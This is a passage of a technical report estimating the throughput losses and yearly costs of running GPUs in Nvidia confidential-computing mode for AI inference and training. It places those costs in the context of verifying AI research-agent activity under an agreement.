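| Path | Measurement | Normal mode | CC mode | Source |
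|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Large copies | 55 GB/s | 11 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Commands | Time to submit one | 3.5 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| GPU to GPU | Short writes | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| GPU to GPU | Adding up results across four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inside the GPU | Matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second | 1,574 | 1,570 | Yin and Wang |

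Confidential computing slowed matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, by 0.2%. It slowed a test that mainly read and wrote the GPU's own memory by 9%.

In CC mode, copies from the CPU to the GPU lose four-fifths of their speed, but this hardly matters for text because it is so small. If each token ID takes four bytes, all 400,000 tokens of the example run cross in about 0.15 milliseconds. The slowdown matters more when loading a model. A 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load in CC mode with the standard loader. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel.

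Encryption doesn't explain all of the delay between GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report that each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in CC mode on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links. Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, suspect that bookkeeping by Nvidia's firmware adds to the delay. In CC mode, Blackwell GPUs also have to add up their results themselves. The switch between them can normally do this, but it is outside the trusted area and can't read encrypted data.

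### Twelve microseconds per command

A model generates text in passes, each of which adds one token to every reply in the current batch. Asad and Grunseid estimate the time that CC mode adds to a pass on one GPU as

added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

The share of throughput lost is then the added time divided by the new total time.

They compared this with a 9-billion-parameter model running on the serving program vLLM. With eight requests in the batch, throughput fell 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, and each pass took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. The difference of about 2.3 milliseconds corresponds to some 185 commands.

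A server can therefore reduce the loss by sending fewer commands or by doing more work in each pass, for example with a bigger batch or a larger model. The formula gives these losses:

| Commands per pass | Pass normally takes 4.5 ms | Pass normally takes 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.6% |

The number of commands the CPU sends depends mostly on the software. A server can record a fixed sequence of GPU commands as a CUDA graph and start the whole sequence with one command. In a test program with 181 commands per pass, CC mode reduced throughput by 58% when the CPU sent each command separately and by 3% when it used a graph. The vLLM server in the other test also used graphs, but it split them at every attention layer and so still sent many commands.

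The formula's figure of 12 microseconds per command is a minimum. At that rate, 181 separate commands should add 2.2 milliseconds to a pass, but they added 3.7 milliseconds. When eight GPUs formed one confidential group, each command took about 31 microseconds.

Yin and Wang traced almost all of vLLM's slowdown on a B300 to small copies from the CPU to the GPU, about six per pass. Each copy took 1.4 milliseconds on average in CC mode, compared with 0.03 normally. They ruled out commands as the cause because sending every command separately slowed the model equally in both modes. However, Verma and Drean also found that commands took 3.5 times as long on a B300. Both explanations may be right for different models and software versions. An operator predicting the slowdown should count small copies as well as commands.

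### A wait after every token

The largest slowdown in these tests comes from sending a very small amount of data, the new tokens, from the GPU back to the CPU after each pass. Normally this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next pass. In CC mode the program that requested the copy has to wait until it finishes, so the CPU starts preparing the next pass late and the GPU sits idle.

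Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of confidential computing on an 8-billion-parameter model, using SGLang instead of vLLM. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by 39%, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Its power draw fell from 687 watts to 543 because it was idle more often.

The remedy is to have a separate worker thread do the copying, since it can wait without holding up the rest of the program. Nvidia has written patches for SGLang that do this. In one test on a single GPU, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without CC mode.

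### Results on eight B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran all their tests on one server with eight B200s. They compared pairs of runs that used the same GPUs and disks and identical copies of the model, and differed only in the GPU's CC setting and whether the virtual machine was confidential. They restarted the server before each run because leftovers from earlier work could distort the result. One early test without a restart showed a loss of 16% when the true figure was 2%.

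| Setup | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One GPU, no background copies in either mode | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 2–3% |
| One GPU, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 3% |

The patched and unpatched results for one GPU come from different models. A 72-billion-parameter model takes longer for each pass than an 8-billion one, so it would probably have slowed less even without the patches. The figure of under 1% applies to prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 256. Across ten other combinations of lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

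Confidential computing slows eight GPUs more than it slows four, because more GPUs take part in each encrypted exchange. The extra GPUs add little for this model, since four deliver 94% of the throughput of eight.

The length of the reply matters more than the number of GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, 32 requests at once and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the losses were:

| Tokens in each reply | Throughput lost |
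|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

The encrypted links between GPUs slow a model most while it processes the prompt, because it processes the whole prompt at once and the GPUs have to exchange results for all the tokens. While the model writes its reply, the exchanges are small, and much of the time is spent reading from each GPU's own memory. A longer reply therefore spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens.

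The last figure in the table is probably too low. It comes from a single run, and another run with the same settings showed a loss of 4.8%. Two sets of five repeats gave 2.8% and 3.6%, so about 3% is a better estimate.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in finding small slowdowns. Their method is careful, though, and they report the bad results with unpatched software. Most of the tests on Blackwell have a similar conflict of interest, because Nvidia sells the chips and Tinfoil sells services that use confidential computing, as does Phala, which employs Yin and Wang.

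### What this means for agents

Agents may not have the largest slowdowns in this range, even though they read much more than they write. Most of what they read is re-sent context, which the server doesn't have to process again if the GPUs still hold the results of the earlier computation, known as the KV cache.

In the TraceLab coding sessions, each step added about 1,255 tokens of new input and 520 tokens of output. In the closest test by Asad and Grunseid, with 1,024 tokens in and 512 out, the loss was 10.1%. That figure is only a rough guide to an agent's loss, because the test prompts were random text with no earlier conversation.

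If the server has lost the cache, it must process the whole conversation again. The slowdown from confidential computing then depends on how the model is divided among the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested two arrangements with replies of 256 tokens. In one, pairs of GPUs shared the attention calculations for each request and had to combine their results. In the other, each GPU handled attention for its own requests.

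| Input tokens | GPUs share attention (MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs) | GPUs work separately on attention (Qwen3.5-397B, eight GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

A longer input means more encrypted traffic when GPUs share attention, but otherwise it mostly means more calculation, which CC mode barely slows. The two tests also used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing attention. Both ran with some of the usual speed features switched off, which makes the losses higher than they would be in normal service. With the usual settings, even eight GPUs that shared attention showed no measurable loss on inputs of 32,768 tokens and replies of 2,048.

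A lab that tunes its software could therefore expect its agents to lose between 2% and 15% of throughput, and a suitable arrangement of GPUs could keep the loss near the lower end.

CC mode can also slow agents after they wait for a tool. During the wait, the server may move an agent's KV cache to the CPU's memory to make room for other requests, and the cache must later return over the slow encrypted path. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 with caches of about 1.1 GiB. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off the background copies reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

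Larger caches take longer to restore. If each token of context needs 50 KB, the example run's average context of 201,000 tokens would need a 10 GB cache. Restoring it would take 0.9 seconds at 11 GB/s, compared with 0.2 seconds normally. If the cache were restored at every step, the extra time would add up to more than two minutes in a run of at least 33 minutes, or about 7%. A model divided among eight GPUs has eight paths for loading the cache, which could reduce the delay to less than 1%. The GPUs can also work on other requests while a cache is being restored, so the lab's throughput would fall by less than these percentages.

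These tests measure the model, not the agent's tools. If the tools also run in the confidential virtual machine, as they should for a trustworthy log, their disk and network traffic goes through another staging buffer. None of the studies measured how much this slows a compiler or a test suite.

### Higher losses in a Mozilla study

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses than the tuned B200 tests did. The three work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, and used Google cloud machines with one H100 each. They report "gaps" of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another, but they divide the difference by the throughput in CC mode. As shares of normal throughput, the losses are smaller:

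| Model | Normal tokens per second | In CC mode | Reported gap | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 993.80 | 820.31 | 21.1% | 17.5% |

Both ways of counting are useful. An operator who loses 15.0% of its throughput needs 17.7% more GPUs to do the same work.

The server was probably overloaded in this test, because it received ten requests a second for Mistral-7B and completed at most about 1.5 a second in a separate test. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds in normal mode and 341 seconds in CC mode, and most of that must have been time in a queue. The results therefore describe a machine at its limit, which is the relevant case for a data center that runs at full capacity.

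In a second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, losses ranged from about 10% to 17%. The larger model also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode, instead of 40.

Software is the most likely reason for the difference from the B200 results. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't name their serving program or trace where the time went, but other tests of ordinary software on Hopper chips gave similar figures. Yin and Wang's H200 lost 11% with vLLM's default settings. Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14% on a busy Hopper system.

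The models were also small. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so each pass is short and fixed delays take up a large share of it. Wang and colleagues also compared separate cloud machines of the same type, which could differ in other ways, whereas Asad and Grunseid switched confidential computing on and off on one server.

The first public measurements on Hopper were more encouraging. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. It already identified transfers between the CPU and the GPU as the main cause of the overhead.

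### Other tests on newer chips

Confidential computing slows faster chips by a larger percentage, because the calculations take less time while the added delays stay about the same. With the same software and model, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, and 26% on the much faster B300.

Results on the B300 range from 1% to more than half of throughput:

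| Test | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | Patched SGLang | 2.0–7.5% |
| Nvidia, 8,192 in and 1,024 out | Patched SGLang | 1.0–3.6% |
| Verma and Drean, one GPU | TensorRT-LLM, adapted to CC mode | About 1% |
| Verma and Drean, one GPU | vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean, eight GPUs | vLLM | 30–57% |
| Yin and Wang, one GPU, dense models | vLLM | 13–14% |
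| Yin and Wang, one GPU, mixture-of-experts models | vLLM | 25–28% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing. Averaged over the seven levels of load tested, the loss was 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones, so Nvidia's figure is slightly too high.

The worst results for eight GPUs came when the server handled only one to four requests at a time, which a large data center would normally avoid by serving many users together. When requests arrived slowly enough to leave the server partly idle, Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1%, which an operator would hardly notice.

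Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, slow down more because they cross the boundary between CPU and GPU more often. Many of the largest models are this type.

Yin and Wang also tried a simple fix, a setting that switches off vLLM's background copies. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it cut the slowdown from 21% to 9%. They attribute only about 1% to CC mode itself, because the setting also slows the server by 8% in normal mode. But an operator without CC mode would leave the background copies on, so 9% is the figure to use for the slowdown an agreement would cause.

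Speculative decoding, which drafts tokens with a small model, needs more exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. On one Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that confidential computing added 21% to 26% to the time per token without speculative decoding, and about 70% with it. If throughput falls in proportion, the throughput loss rises from about 20% to 41%. A lab that relies on speculative decoding should measure its performance in CC mode before estimating costs.

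In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" on its new Rubin chips, which have the third version of its confidential computing technology. But the percentage slowdown could be larger on faster chips if the delay from CC mode doesn't shrink too. Adding 0.4 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond pass reduces speed by 2%. If a new chip finished the same pass in 2 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce speed by 17%.

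A standard called TDISP could remove much of the delay by letting the GPU exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine. The hardware would encrypt the data, so it would not have to pass through the bounce buffer. TDISP needs support from the chips, the drivers and the operating system, and in June 2026 the server that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

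## Confidential computing for training, and the bill for a whole data center

The slowdown from running every chip in the reference data center in CC mode would waste computing worth roughly $50 million to $210 million a year. The lower figure applies if the chips only serve models, using well-tuned software, and the higher one if they only train models. By comparison, storing the middle case's logs costs $1.3 million a year.

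### Training on one server

Agents that do AI research launch training jobs, and CC mode usually slows training more than it slows well-tuned inference. Asad and Grunseid used the eight-GPU B200 server from their inference tests to train a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model. The table shows the time for one update, in which the model processes a batch of text and the software adjusts its weights.

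| Model | Normal mode | CC mode | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 12% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 10% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 19% |

Asad and Grunseid give the first two losses as 13% and 11%, because they divide the extra time by the normal time.

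The slowdown comes from the traffic between GPUs, which CC mode encrypts. The calculations themselves ran as fast as they did without it. Each GPU held a slice of every layer of the dense model, so all eight had to add up their partial results at each layer. In the mixture-of-experts model, the GPUs held different components and sent each token to the components it needed.

Training is more like reading a prompt than writing a reply, because the GPUs exchange results for a whole batch of text at once. They exchange results again on the way back through the layers, when the software calculates how to change the weights.

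Adding up results across four GPUs took 19% longer in CC mode. That slowdown alone could add 1.85 seconds to the dense model's update only if exchanges between GPUs took up 10 of the 13.95 seconds. Short messages slow down much more and probably account for part of the delay.

The 8-bit result is a poor guide to other systems. Labs use 8-bit arithmetic because it is normally faster, but here it was slower than 16-bit arithmetic even without CC mode. Asad and Grunseid argue that CC mode slows 8-bit training more because the exchanges take up a larger share of a shorter update. That doesn't fit their timings, since the update wasn't shorter and CC mode added 3.5 seconds to it. CC mode may instead slow 8-bit training more because it needs extra short messages to keep number ranges consistent across GPUs.

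The reference data center has Hopper chips, and the links between them are unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that H100s would have to send traffic between GPUs through the CPU to keep it secure. An operator could leave the links unencrypted and perhaps lose less throughput, but anyone who tapped them could read the data. The estimates below use the Blackwell figures.

### Why an earlier study found far larger losses

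*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found slowdowns that would make confidential training impractical. On four GPUs, an update took on average 8.68 times as long as without confidential computing, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019.

In these tests, every GPU held a full copy of the model and worked on different data. The GPUs then combined their proposed changes to the weights by passing pieces of them around a ring. With *n* GPUs, one exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. In each round, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If an update involves *k* separate exchanges, each GPU has to perform

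4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2 XL uses 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Combining the changes into fewer, larger exchanges cut its slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. Even that is a loss of 67% of throughput.

These figures overstate the losses on current chips. Nvidia had not released drivers for this kind of training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. The links between Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware that works at nearly full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. GPT-2 XL also processed only one item per GPU at a time, which left little computation to spread the encryption delay over.

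### Training across many servers

Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs, and public tests of CC mode at that scale are hard to find. Asad and Grunseid measured only one server.

CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card copy data directly to and from a GPU's memory. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, then to the other GPU. The path between a GPU and its CPU runs at about 10 GB/s because the current software encrypts with only one processor core per GPU. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

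Suppose many servers train the 41-billion-parameter model together, each with its own copy. At two bytes per parameter, the changes to the weights take up 82 GB, or about 10 GB per GPU. Combining them in a ring makes each GPU send and receive about 20 GB, which takes 0.4 seconds with a 50 GB/s network card. At 10 GB/s, it takes 2 seconds, or 4 if sending and receiving share the same core. By a rough estimate, adding this to the times for a single server raises the loss from 12% to between 20% and 28%.

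The estimate assumes the GPUs wait during the exchange. A lab could reduce the performance loss by processing more text before each exchange or by exchanging data while the GPUs calculate. The second method is harder in CC mode because many data copies can't run in the background.

Larger groups of directly linked GPUs would keep more traffic off the network. In October 2026, Nvidia extended its confidential computing to racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). For its newer Rubin chips, Nvidia describes a single protected group of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with "near-native performance", but it gives no training figures.

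The TDISP standard could eventually restore direct copies between the network card and the GPU, if both support it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that any switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let the encrypted traffic through.

Many research experiments are small enough to avoid the network. A five-minute experiment on one GPU also has no traffic between GPUs, but it is so short that startup time matters. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start and attest to its software. If this added 30 seconds to every five-minute experiment, throughput would fall by 9%.

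An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping the machine running between experiments. But an attestation made at startup doesn't cover code that an agent writes an hour later, so the approved software would have to record each new program before running it and keep that program from tampering with the recorder.

### Day-to-day work in CC mode

CC mode disables the profilers that show engineers how long each GPU operation takes, because detailed timings could leak secrets. The usual GPU timers also become unreliable and can return negative times. These changes can slow engineers' work. They can also slow the model, because serving software often times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest. In CC mode it may pick a slower version unless a patch makes it use another clock.

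A lab that writes its own kernels, or has agents write them, would therefore want some machines outside CC mode. An agreement would have to limit the number of these machines and provide another way to check what they do.

Operators also have to maintain more specialized software. In June 2026, the patch that moves copying to a separate worker thread was not yet standard in the main serving programs. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* recommends a recent version of the encryption library OpenSSL for speed. It also warns that some functions of CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs, don't work in CC mode. According to Nvidia's release notes, an earlier driver required a special version of the Linux kernel on servers with Intel's protected virtual machines, and B200s in single-GPU mode could not yet replace their encryption keys during use.

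Every software update changes what the hardware attests to, so the verifier has to approve the new version before the lab installs it. A frontier lab may change its software several times a day. If each approval took a week, the delay could bother researchers more than the slowdown does.

Ten extra engineers, at the salary assumed for the archive's staff, would add $3 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the lost computing.

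### The yearly bill

In the reference data center of 100,000 GPUs, a 3% loss is equivalent to switching off 3,000 GPUs, and a 12% loss to switching off 12,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, these losses cost $53 million and $210 million a year.

The $2 hourly price is an assumption, and rental prices change quickly. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that rental prices have fallen in Asia after the US closed routes for smuggling GPUs to China. Each $1 change in the hourly price changes the annual cost by $26 million at a 3% loss and by $105 million at a 12% loss.

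For other cases, the yearly cost is

*N* × *r* × 8,760 × *s* × *L*

where *N* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the hourly price of one GPU, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, *s* is the share of GPUs in CC mode, and *L* is their average throughput loss. The next table assumes a loss of 3% for inference and 12% for training.

| Work on the GPUs in CC mode | Average loss | 10% of GPUs | 50% of GPUs | All GPUs |
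|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inference | 3% | $5 million | $26 million | $53 million |
| 70% inference, 30% training | 5.7% | $10 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Half and half | 7.5% | $13 million | $66 million | $131 million |
| All training | 12% | $21 million | $105 million | $210 million |

Even the smallest amount in the table is four times the cost of the archive.

Losses can be larger than this, especially when agents give short replies or the software is ordinary. The following cases assume all GPUs run in CC mode and spend half their time on training.

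| Case | Inference loss | Training loss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results | 1% | 10% | $96 million |
| Figures used above | 3% | 12% | $131 million |
| Agents with short replies | 15% | 12% | $237 million |
| Training across many servers | 3% | 25% | $245 million |
| Ordinary serving software | 25% | 12% | $324 million |

Good serving software would save $193 million a year compared with ordinary software, so a lab under such a rule would have a strong incentive to tune it. The loss from training across servers is harder to avoid because it depends on hardware and drivers that a lab doesn't control.

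These amounts are based on chips that are always busy. A data center with spare capacity could absorb part of the slowdown at no cost, but if a lab can sell everything its chips produce, its lost sales would exceed the rental price of the lost computing. If computing makes up a tenth of the API price, a 3% loss across a data center that only serves customers would reduce sales by about $530 million a year.

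### CC mode on only some machines

A lab could run its research agents and their experiments in CC mode and leave it off on the machines that serve customers. If research needed a tenth of the GPUs and half of that work were training, the slowdown would cost $13 million a year instead of $131 million.

The verifier would then have trustworthy logs from 10,000 GPUs and much weaker evidence about the other 90,000. Logs from these 10,000 are much weaker evidence than logs from a random sample of the same size, because the prover knows in advance which machines are in CC mode and can run a forbidden experiment on one that isn't. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* similarly argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data center that hold them.

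Partial coverage is more useful if the other machines are poorly suited to research, or if the verifier checks them in some other way. For example, it could replay random samples of their customer traffic and compare the work it finds with the chips' power use.

Putting every GPU in CC mode would close this gap only if the verifier had a complete list of the chips. The verifier wouldn't expect an attestation from a GPU missing from the list, so that GPU could run any workload without its missing attestation being noticed.

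### Recording without protected GPUs

Cheaper arrangements leave the GPUs in normal mode. The table compares them with CC mode, assuming that protection slows CPUs by 10%. That figure is a guess, since none of the tests measured an agent's tools.

| Arrangement | Extra cost per year | What a dishonest prover could still do |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs in CC mode | $131 million | Break the hardware's protection |
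| A tenth of GPUs in CC mode | $13 million | Run forbidden work on the others |
| Agents' tools on protected CPUs | $28,000 for research agents | Falsify the model's replies or training results |
| Logging service on protected CPUs | $44,000 | Send false records or leave out whole runs |
| Taps at the data center's edge | Mainly equipment and staff | Do hidden work if the results stay inside |

In the cheapest useful version, only the logging service runs in a confidential virtual machine on a CPU. Ten such servers at $5 an hour each cost $438,000 a year, so a 10% slowdown would add about $44,000. The verifier can confirm that the approved program received the records, numbered them and hashed them correctly, but not that the records are true, because they come from machines the prover controls.

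Protecting the agent's harness and tools as well gives the verifier more direct evidence. The harness handles each instruction, command and tool output itself, so the prover can't rewrite them on the way to the log. On the lower estimate, the example lab's research agents take about 4 billion steps a year. If each step uses one processor core for five seconds, the tools use 5.6 million core-hours a year. At 5 cents per core-hour, that costs $280,000, and 10% of that is $28,000.

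The model's replies and the results of training jobs still come from unprotected GPUs. A prover could have a different model write the replies, or report an invented validation score. Replaying a random sample would test the replies and cost much less than running every GPU in CC mode, but it would not test the scores or reveal an agent that the prover runs outside the protected environment.

The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose don't depend on the prover's software and needn't reduce the GPUs' throughput. But they miss work whose results stay inside the data center, which is often the case for a research agent's work. They also need physical monitoring of the site, because a secret cable or radio would bypass them.

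Unlike the taps, CC mode requires both countries to trust the same chips. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's system has proprietary components and undocumented functions, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A software patch can't remove a backdoor built into the chip, so a country that suspects one may prefer taps it can inspect, even though they reveal less.
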